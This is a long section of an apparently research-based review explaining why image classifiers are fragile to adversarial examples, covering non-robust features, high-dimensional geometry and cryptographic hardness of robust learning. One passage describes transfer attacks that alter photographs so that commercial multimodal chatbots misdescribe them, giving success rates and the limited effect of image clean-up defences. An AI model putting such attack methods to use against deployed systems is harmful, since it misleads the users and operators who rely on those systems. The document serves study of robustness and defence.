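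He also showed that overfitting can cause vulnerability by itself. He trained classifiers to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A simple classifier can do this even if an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a deep network that had trained until it memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image when the attacker could change each pixel by only 0.01.

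Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the useful non-robust features would remain. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone is the cause. They add that networks trained on the shifted-label photographs rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. This seems to depend on the attack. When Nakkiran altered the photographs with a standard attack under an ℓ∞ limit, the new network matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the true ones (23.7%). Still, 23.7% is far more than a network relying only on visible content should get.

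In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful these features are. They built similar datasets and used them to train networks by methods that first learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. On CIFAR-10, robust features always preserved at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method reached with unaltered images, while non-robust features preserved as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to learning from labels. This doesn't rescue premise 3, which relies on matching human labels. But they also found that networks trained on the robust dataset held up poorly against stronger attacks, so the mislabelled photographs are better evidence than that dataset.

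Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. Features that share space interfere with each other, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. This explanation may be compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. No single explanation is generally accepted.

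### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

A small mathematical model by Tsipras and colleagues shows why a network might use fragile features even when a robust one is available. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many fragile features, say 10,000, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0.02 × y, so each leans only slightly towards the label.

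The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the lean of 0.02 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The lean is now two standard deviations, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.04 can move each weak feature's average from 0.02 × y to −0.02 × y. This shift is tiny compared with the random spread of 1, but it reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 can't change its sign.

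A developer who only wants accuracy would use both kinds of feature. The table includes the accuracy, for this example, of the best possible combination, which gives each piece of evidence its proper weight in the log odds.

| Classifier | No attack | Weak features shifted by 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of both | 99.2% | 9.8% |

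No cleverer design can avoid this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p),

provided that the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice its lean. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

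The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right, which means following the weak features against the strong one. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and changes the weak features to indicate the other category. The result looks exactly like an input from that category whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least four times out of five, and is wrong each time it does. At best it is right on a fifth of the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature, which is 19% of all inputs.

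This conflict between accuracy and robustness exists even when the developer knows the distribution perfectly, so more data wouldn't help. It is less certain whether real photographs present the same conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one. On photographs, the most robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered images, which is consistent with the trade-off but doesn't prove that it is unavoidable.

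The model also fits the suggestion by Tsipras and colleagues that machines outscore people on some benchmarks by using brittle features. In the example, a person would be the classifier that uses only the strong feature, and would score about four percentage points below the machine unless someone attacked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that people also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have only a short time to look.

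Premise 3 fails here because a label records which category a person chose, but not what in the image led to that choice. Training a network to agree with the labels encourages it to use any pattern that predicts them, including patterns that people don't use. Raising agreement from 95% to 99% can make the network less robust if the extra accuracy comes from those patterns.

### Current multimodal models

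Multimodal chatbots, which take both images and text, learn from far more varied data than CIFAR-10, but the effect persists. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked commercial models whose weights are secret. Over 300 gradient steps, they altered each photograph so that five openly available models would represent it like a different, target picture, and relied on the alterations transferring to the commercial models. They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph, and another AI model judged whether the description matched the target.

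In August 2026, this succeeded for 56% to 61% of 1,000 photographs with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 76% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were fooled somewhat less often than their predecessors, GPT-5.5 (70%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (82%), but the Google model was fooled slightly more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash (78%). Simple ways of cleaning up the image gave limited protection. On six slightly older models, JPEG compression reduced the average success rate from 86% to 80%, and the best of the six clean-up methods reduced it to 59%.

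Jia and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so a careful viewer might notice some of them. Their success rate also measures how well the description fits the target picture, not what people see. Still, the errors can be blatant. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants.

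Other tests give reason to be cautious about the exact rates. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which also reports failures in image moderation, notes that its results don't show that all models are equally vulnerable. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, found that optimised image changes transfer unevenly. When its developers checked whether the original label still applied after each attack, they had to exclude many apparent successes.

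## Two spheres: near-zero error with mistakes close to typical points

Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, which makes it hard to determine why image classifiers are fragile. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this difficulty with an artificial task they could analyse exactly. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and the other half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier must identify which sphere a point is on.

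The correct label depends only on a point's distance from the centre, which is always either 1 or 1.3. An attacker who moves a point along its sphere can't change the correct label, however far the point moves. Premise 4, that the label stays clear on inputs an attacker chooses, therefore holds on the spheres by construction.

### Errors that 20 million test points missed

Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about one in 6.7 million.

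They then searched for errors with the gradient method that attackers use on images. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original length to keep it on its sphere. The search found errors on the spheres themselves. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was 0.18 away on average. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

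The number of dimensions made a large difference. The search found no errors in tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, although that doesn't prove there were none. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7.

Gilmer and colleagues also drew flat slices through the 500-dimensional space, each cutting the two spheres in two circles. On a slice in random directions, the network's decision boundary ran almost exactly midway between the circles. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network misclassified the whole outer circle. These misclassified regions take up so little of the sphere that random test points almost never land in them.

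### Why the errors are close to typical points

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let d be the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any classifier that makes errors on at most half of the inner sphere, d can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Φ⁻¹ reverses this and turns a probability back into a value of t.

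With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With an error rate of one in a million, it is 4.75/22.4, or about 0.21. Reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the limit.

The theorem is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that covers more than a tiny share of the space. Treating one coordinate as height helps show why this happens on a sphere. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a random point's height is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, so a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, far from most of the globe.

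With 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin explain in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that each square is therefore only 1/500 on average, so most points have a height close to 0. A typical height is about 0.045, so nearly the whole surface is close to the equator, whichever direction counts as up. A cap that covers 1% of the surface now starts at a height of about 0.10, and most points are about that far from it. A cap is the best case for the classifier, because errors that cover the same area in any other shape are at least as close to the other points on average.

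Bastounis and colleagues apply the same argument to a task whose two categories are the northern and southern halves of a single sphere. Most points on this sphere are close to the true boundary, so a small change can alter the correct label, as in the parity example. The two-sphere task avoids this problem because its categories are 0.3 apart.

To compare real networks with the theorem's limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, on between 1,000 points and an unlimited supply. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure its error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the limit. The most accurate networks made too few errors for this comparison, but the errors of the one that passed 20 million tests seem to be closer to typical points than the geometry requires. By the same formula, a cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000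 points on the inner sphere, so the test would have found around 300 errors instead of none.

### A rule that solves the task

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors, and Bubeck and colleagues reply that it is easy to construct one that makes none. This classifier measures a point's length and answers "inner" if the length is below a cutoff, such as 1.15. Moving a point changes its length by at most the distance moved, so with that cutoff the classifier stays correct after any change smaller than 0.15, even if the attacker moves the point off its sphere. No classifier can guarantee more, because a change of 0.15 can bring points from both spheres to the same place. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that the task is hard only for particular kinds of network.

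The results for a second design of network, which squares its internal values, support this reply. After a rotation of the coordinates, this network's answer depends on whether

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

is above 1, where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's are weights that the network learns. If all the weights are equal, this is the length rule. The network is right about every point on both spheres exactly when every weight is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1.

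After training on 50 million points, all 500 weights were in this range, so the network had no errors for an attacker to find. After training on one million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its weights were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues give two counts of these weights, 325 with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and 394 with an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

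An invented example shows how a network can be so accurate with the wrong weights. Suppose 250 weights are 0.5 and the other 250 are 1.1, all of them wrong. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so the weighted sum is about 0.8. For a typical point on the outer sphere, the sum is 1.69 times as large, or about 1.35. These sums vary by only a few hundredths, so random points practically never fall on the wrong side of 1. But an attacker can move a typical inner point to another point on the inner sphere, about 0.36 away, that has five-sixths of its squared length in the coordinates with weight 1.1. The sum then reaches 1, and any further movement in that direction makes the network answer "outer". Like a non-robust feature of a photograph, the sum separates typical inputs correctly, but an attacker can manipulate it.

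A network can even ignore much of the input and still make almost no errors. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier that uses only 38% of the coordinates could have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

In another experiment, the squaring network started with all its weights in the correct range and then went through ordinary training. The average loss on test data fell, but the worst case got worse, and within 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. The loss rewards confidence in the right answer on typical points, and it doesn't penalise a weight for leaving the safe range if typical points are unaffected.

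This is strong evidence against premise 3, that matching labels on typical inputs finds a robust classifier. The other premises hold in this case. The length rule is a robust classifier, and the squaring network learned one from 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that uses distances between points and should produce a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about 1.41 apart, while a pair that includes a point on the outer sphere is usually at least 1.64 apart. For some other tasks, a robust classifier exists but learning it may take too much computation.

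### Random noise and the nearest error

The distribution of photographs is unknown, but if an experimenter adds random noise to one photograph, the distribution of the noisy copies is known exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to apply concentration of measure to real images. Suppose the experimenter adds an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. If μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of

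−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

from an error.

The formula comes from the case where a flat surface separates the errors from the correct answers. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface can carry a copy across it, and that part has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixel values. If the surface is at distance D from the original photograph, the share of copies that cross it is Φ(−D/σ), and solving for D gives the formula. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given μ, no other arrangement of errors keeps them further from the typical noisy copy.

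A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, which is about 1/170 of the noise's length. If it gets one in a million wrong, that distance rises only to 0.48. Large random changes rarely reach these nearby errors because they are almost entirely in irrelevant directions.

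The guarantee covers noisy copies of a photograph but not the original, which may be further from an error. For the original, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs by comparing the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary.

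Individual images can differ from the prediction. For one picture of a panda, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle, and the formula predicted an image with that label at a distance of 0.246. A search found one at 0.189. A second search, which accepted any wrong label, found an image classified as an indri (a kind of lemur) at 0.024. One adversarially trained network for MNIST digits didn't follow the pattern because it had become more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

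These results suggest that small adversarial changes exist largely because networks make mistakes on noisy images, but the results don't explain those mistakes, which persist even after training on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of up to σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

The inequality makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it would also apply to a person who always gave the same answer to the same picture. For at least half of the noisy copies of the photograph above to be further than 2 from any error, the error rate in noise would have to be below 10⁻⁸⁸. A change of size 2, spread evenly, is only about 1.3 of the 256 brightness levels per value. If people are that robust, their error rate in noise must be too low for any test to confirm. A classifier that matches them on every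 noisy picture in a large test could still be far less robust.

### Whether photographs behave like spheres

If ordinary photographs were spread out as evenly as points on a sphere, premise 1, that a robust classifier exists, would require an extremely low error rate. Gilmer and colleagues found that even simple images are spread less evenly than that. They constructed a region that contains about 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a region at the far end of one of those directions can contain 1% of the images and still be far from most of the rest. No trained network has this region as its set of errors, but its existence means that geometry alone doesn't force errors to be as close as 1.3.

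*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for CIFAR-10. It estimates that concentration would still allow an imperfect classifier to have more than 93% robust accuracy within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with about 75% for the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison. The estimate doesn't show that anyone can learn such a classifier. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) explains how one could exist in theory, by constructing robust classifiers for categories that each occupy only a small part of a sphere.

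The most recent test, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), found more mixed results. It used photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated images that a network had to match to the program that made them. As the resolution increased, the share of the space that each category occupied shrank at least exponentially, so one of the best-known theorems on why adversarial examples are inevitable gives no useful limit. Attacks still became easier, as measured by the mean squared change per pixel value. Between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images became about 6 times smaller for food and more than 20 times smaller for the AI-generated images.

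Part of this trend depends on the choice of measure. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 size of the required change grew somewhat, even though the change to each value became smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the images or the design of the networks causes the effect. Until someone separates these causes, the two-sphere task only partly explains why such small changes to photographs cause errors.

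## Tasks where a robust classifier exists but cannot be learned efficiently

On the two spheres, a robust rule was easy to state, and one network learned it from examples. Researchers have used cryptography to build other tasks for which a fast robust classifier exists. If some standard cryptographic conjectures are true, no learner can find that classifier in a feasible amount of time. Premise 2, that a machine can learn a robust classifier with feasible amounts of data and computing, would then be false as a general law.

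### Five possible worlds

Bubeck and colleagues originally gave four possible explanations for why known classifiers are fragile. Later the same year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added a case they had missed, in which a robust classifier exists as a mathematical function but no computer can evaluate it in a reasonable time. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, arranged the explanations as five possible worlds:

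1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but they all take too long to run.
3. A fast robust classifier exists, but learning one takes too much data.
4. A fast robust classifier exists and a modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but finding it takes too much computing.
5. A fast robust classifier exists and there is an efficient way to learn it, though perhaps nobody has discovered it yet.

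Different tasks can belong to different worlds. If people are robust at a task, it can't belong to World 1 or 2, because the brain is a robust classifier for it that runs quickly. Premise 2 fails in Worlds 3 and 4.

"Efficient" here means polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Degwekar and colleagues warn that this is a coarse measure. A task can belong to World 5 even if learning it would take more computation than any developer could carry out.

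### A tag and a secret key

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues built their task from a pseudorandom generator, a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Each input is a tag bit followed by a long string. Inputs in the first category have tag 0 and a pseudorandom string, while those in the second have tag 1 and a truly random string.

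A learner can discover from a few examples that the tag gives the answer, and it then classifies every ordinary input correctly. But the tag is an extreme case of a non-robust feature, and an attacker can set every tag to 0 by changing at most one bit per input. The learner then has to distinguish the two kinds of string without the tag. If it could do this noticeably better than by guessing, it would efficiently detect pseudorandom strings, and the generator would not be secure.

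A robust classifier still exists, because pseudorandom strings are rare. Suppose the generator turns 1,000-bit seeds into 2,000-bit strings. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outputs among 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and fewer than one random string in 10¹⁸ is within 200 bit flips of an output. A classifier with unlimited time could ignore the tag, compare the string with every output, and answer "pseudorandom" if any is within 100 flips. It would almost never be wrong, even if an attacker flipped 100 bits.

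Running this classifier would take far too long. To get a fast one, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. In the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, the secret is a pair of large primes, p and q, that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The creator of the task reveals only their product, N. All the arithmetic is modulo N, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N.

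Both kinds of string begin with a random seed, which determines a starting number x₀ that is a square modulo N. The remaining bits are coin flips in a truly random string, but in a pseudorandom string they come from a chain of square roots starting at x₀. Each number in the chain is the one square root of the previous number that is itself a square modulo N, and each bit indicates whether that number is odd.

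For example, take p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77, and let x₀ be 4. Modulo 77, the square roots of 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. Only 9 is a square, so it comes next in the chain, followed by 25 and 16. The first three bits are therefore 1, 1 and 0. Someone who knows p and q can compute the chain quickly and compare it with the string. A truly random string matches the first 100 bits of its chain with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. When p and q are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to compute the chain from N alone.

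A person who holds the key can therefore use a computer to label every string correctly, but no efficient learner can learn to be robust from those labels. This only loosely contradicts the assumption, since nobody can recognise a pseudorandom string by eye. But it does show that even when a fast robust classifier exists, a machine may not be able to learn one efficiently.

### Surviving larger changes

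Bubeck, Lee and colleagues had stated that the key gives a fast classifier that withstands very large changes, but Degwekar and colleagues found that a few flipped bits in the seed can spoil the whole chain. The key holder can undo the damage by trying every set of flips. In a 2,000-bit string, that takes 2,000 attempts for one flip, about two million for two, and about 3 × 10²⁶ for ten. The fast classifier is therefore known to withstand only a small, fixed number of flips. Whether a better method exists seems to depend on long-standing open questions in computational number theory.

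Degwekar and colleagues solved the problem with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after someone flips some of its bits. A simple code repeats every bit three times and takes a majority vote. Better codes let the decoder recover the message even when an eighth of the bits are flipped, wherever they are.

Their task uses a pseudorandom function F with a secret key k. For each string x, F(x) is a single bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. The two categories are

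0, Encode(x, F(x)) and 1, Encode(x, 1 − F(x)),

where the first bit is again a tag and "Encode" applies the error-correcting code. The key holder decodes the string, computes F(x) and checks whether it matches the last bit of the message. This works even if the attacker has flipped an eighth of the encoded bits. Once the attacker has overwritten the tag, a learner without the key has to predict F(x) for strings it has never seen, and can't do better than guessing.

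Both tasks can seem contrived, because without the tag even ordinary inputs would be impossible to classify. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of the coded task comes from the pseudorandom function and not from the attacker's changes. They also give a task with no tag, which they consider more natural. It uses parity checks, each of which requires a certain set of bits to contain an even number of ones. Strings in one category pass every check, and strings in the other are made by flipping every bit of a string that passes. A learner can work out the checks from ordinary examples by solving linear equations, and can then classify every ordinary input correctly and generate new ones.

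The attacker only has to add random noise. Suppose the strings are 80,000 bits long and the attacker flips 31 bits at random. A check the learner has worked out typically involves about half of all the bits, so the noise makes its result random. But the creator of the task knows 10,000 special checks that involve only 31 bits each. Flipping any one bit almost certainly affects at most 31 of these, so 100 flips affect at most 3,100. Most of the special checks still pass for strings in the first category. They mostly fail for strings in the second, because reversing all 31 bits in a check turns an even number of ones into an odd number. The creator can therefore classify strings by a majority vote of these checks.

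The special checks are combinations of checks the learner already knows, but finding them among all possible combinations is believed to be infeasible for long enough strings. This construction is probably also the most instructive one for premise 3, because the learner can know the distribution of ordinary inputs perfectly and still do no better than guessing under random noise.

### What the theorems assume

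All but one of the results in the table rest on an unproved assumption.

| Task | Changes that a fast classifier with the secret survives | What the result needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and Blum–Blum–Shub string | A small, fixed number of flips | Quadratic residuosity: without the factors of N, nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are squares modulo N, apart from those that an easy test rules out |
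| Tag and coded pseudorandom function | An eighth of the bits | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Parity checks | About the square root of the number of bits | Learning parity with noise: no efficient program can tell slightly corrupted solutions of random linear equations from random strings |
| Tag and coded hard function | No fast robust classifier exists | A function that no efficient program can predict better than by guessing, which mathematicians have proved to exist |

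The task in the last row belongs to World 2. It replaces the pseudorandom function with one that has no short key, so only a classifier with unlimited time can be robust.

The first paper by Bubeck and colleagues avoided cryptographic assumptions in another way, by restricting the learner. In their model, a learner can only ask for averages over the data, not inspect individual examples. Many standard methods can work this way, including gradient descent. They prove that, for one task that is easy to learn when robustness isn't required, any such learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust, even to small changes in the input. The proof doesn't cover methods such as nearest neighbour, which compares a new input with individual training examples, though they believe the task is hard for every method.

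Cryptographic assumptions sometimes fail. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the findings don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. A fast way to factor N would give every learner the Blum–Blum–Shub trapdoor, and that task would no longer be hard. The task with the coded pseudorandom function is more likely to stay hard, because it would become easy only if one-way functions didn't exist, which would also make most of modern cryptography impossible.

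### How much data robustness needs

None of the tasks above are hard for lack of data. World 3, where lack of data is the obstacle, is a separate possibility. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. Each input has d features. In one category, each feature averages either +1 or −1, and in the other the signs are reversed. Each feature also has random noise with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d.

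Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner trains on a single example, which it uses as a template. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by the corresponding feature of the template and adds up the results. This method is right about 99.99% of the time because the weak signals add up, as in the model by Tsipras and colleagues.

But the template is mostly noise. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 moves it against the template's sign, and the noise increases each shift's effect on the total, so the classifier is almost always wrong. A template made of the true averages would almost always withstand the same attack. In this example, averaging ten training examples gives more than 99% robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for attacks of a fixed size, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion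 to √d, whatever the learning method.

The gap depends on the kind of data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any shift smaller than 1 by rounding, and a single example is again enough. Adding a similar rounding step to networks for MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, greatly reduced the number of images they needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack. The best accuracy under attack has since risen to about 75%, so 47% was not a fundamental limit.

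Bubeck and colleagues show that data needs can't be the whole explanation, at least for a broad range of tasks. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing power can find one from relatively few examples. The learner tests every candidate classifier under every allowed change to the training examples and keeps the one that fails on the fewest examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so about d examples are enough for the task of Schmidt and colleagues.

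Suppose a secret key has 1,000 bits, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers, one of which is perfectly robust. A candidate with a robust error above 1% has a probability below 0.99ⁿ of making no robust errors on n random examples. After about 70,000 examples, there is less than a 1% chance that any such candidate has made none. The data is then enough to identify a classifier with a robust error of at most 1%, but finding it by elimination would mean testing more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe.

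The VC dimension measures the richness of a set of classifiers. It is the largest number of inputs that the set can label in every possible combination. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to the VC dimension if the set contains a perfectly robust classifier. The previous bound was exponential. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proves the same result and extends the best possible bound to sets with no perfectly robust classifier. Robust learning therefore needs no more data in the worst case than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make.

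This doesn't contradict the √d gap, because Schmidt and colleagues study a particular kind of data on which ordinary learning needs unusually few examples. The 2026 bounds cover every distribution, including those on which ordinary learning needs as many examples as robust learning.

Both methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data, choosing each to make as few robust errors as possible, and then take a majority vote. A single classifier trained this way can have an error near almost every new input. But different classifiers tend to err in different places, so most of them are right at any one altered input.

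The vote can still require a lot of computation. Montasser proves that, for some sets of classifiers, the number of training runs must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, no matter how many examples the learner has. Many natural sets require far fewer runs, so for them an efficient method of robust training would make robust learning efficient too. In the cryptographic tasks, however, even one run of robust training may be infeasible.

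### From hard tasks back to cryptography

Cryptography can produce tasks that are hard to learn robustly. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. One-way functions, a basic cryptographic tool, must exist if some robust classifier is right at least 90% of the time under every allowed change, while one efficient attack limits every efficiently learned classifier to at most 60% accuracy.

The proof compares two collections of inputs, the attacked inputs from each category. The collections must be very different, because the robust classifier can tell them apart. Yet no efficient program can tell them apart, because such a program would be a learned classifier that beats the attack. A standard theorem in cryptography shows that any such pair of collections can be used to build a one-way function.

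Some of these tasks almost provide public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key can read it. To send a 0 or a 1, the sender draws an input from the corresponding category and applies the attack to it. The recipient then uses the robust classifier to recover the 0 or 1. This works only if senders can generate new inputs and somebody can create the task and its robust classifier together. Degwekar and colleagues note that the second condition may fail for tasks "supplied by nature".

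They say they would be very surprised if natural tasks, such as classifying images, gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest, as an optimistic interpretation, that natural tasks with a robust classifier belong to World 5 and that researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

This suggestion is an inference and not part of the theorem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem's conclusion would not be surprising in itself, but finding such a function in photographs would be, although no theorem rules that out.

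Degwekar and colleagues also note that the converse requires a universal attack, a single procedure that defeats every efficient learner. Real attackers usually tailor their changes to one model, and it isn't known whether a task vulnerable only to tailored attacks would also produce one-way functions.

A later result partly connects the two kinds of attack. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a single attack that works on all defenders, if the successful party has roughly the square of its opponents' computing resources. The attacker may send any inputs that the defender can't tell from ordinary ones, not only slightly altered ones. The caveat still applies, because this attacker needs far more computing than the defenders, while the converse needs one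 efficient attack that defeats efficient learners of every size.

Limits on computing can also help the defender, since errors do little harm if attackers lack the computing power to find them. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a specially modified learning problem with this protection, but leaves open whether natural problems such as image classification can have it too.

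### Whether people have something like a trapdoor

If people really are robust at recognising birds, they must have acquired a robust classifier somehow. Perhaps evolution and a lifetime of experience give them something like a trapdoor, meaning information that makes the task easy but that a machine can't feasibly extract from labelled pictures. This explanation rests on arguments and has not been proved as a theorem.

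The argument in favour is that a little prior information can help enormously. A key of a few thousand bits makes the otherwise infeasible cryptographic tasks easy, and the human genome has room for billions of bits. Prior information can also reduce the amount of data needed. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information about the true averages could get around their lower bound. In the example with 10,000 features, a learner that started with those averages would need no training data.

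But evolution and childhood are also learning processes, with large but limited resources. The hardness theorems apply to any efficient learner, including a population of animals. In the cryptographic tasks, the key holder chose the key first and used it to create the task, so they never had to learn it from examples. If evolution found robust vision by trial and error, then robust vision is probably not hard to learn in the cryptographic sense. It might still have taken more trials than any developer could run, which would put it in World 5 with a very large training requirement.

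The comparison with a trapdoor works better for categories that people created. People designed letters and digits for human eyes, and whether a message is spam depends on what its readers want. In such tasks, people resemble the key holder, because the labels come from their own judgement and the machine is given only those labels. But cryptographers design their functions so that nobody can recover the key from examples. Human perception didn't develop for that purpose, so there is no particular reason to expect its rules to be as hard to learn.

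## Adversarially trained image classifiers compared with people

Nobody has proved that robust vision is hard to learn, so researchers can try to train for it. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack program has just altered to fool it. No other practical method has done as well on the standard tests. Robust accuracy is still far below average-case accuracy, but part of the gap exists because the attacks also change what people see. Premise 1 relies on people as proof that a robust classifier exists, so it matters how robust people are.

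### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

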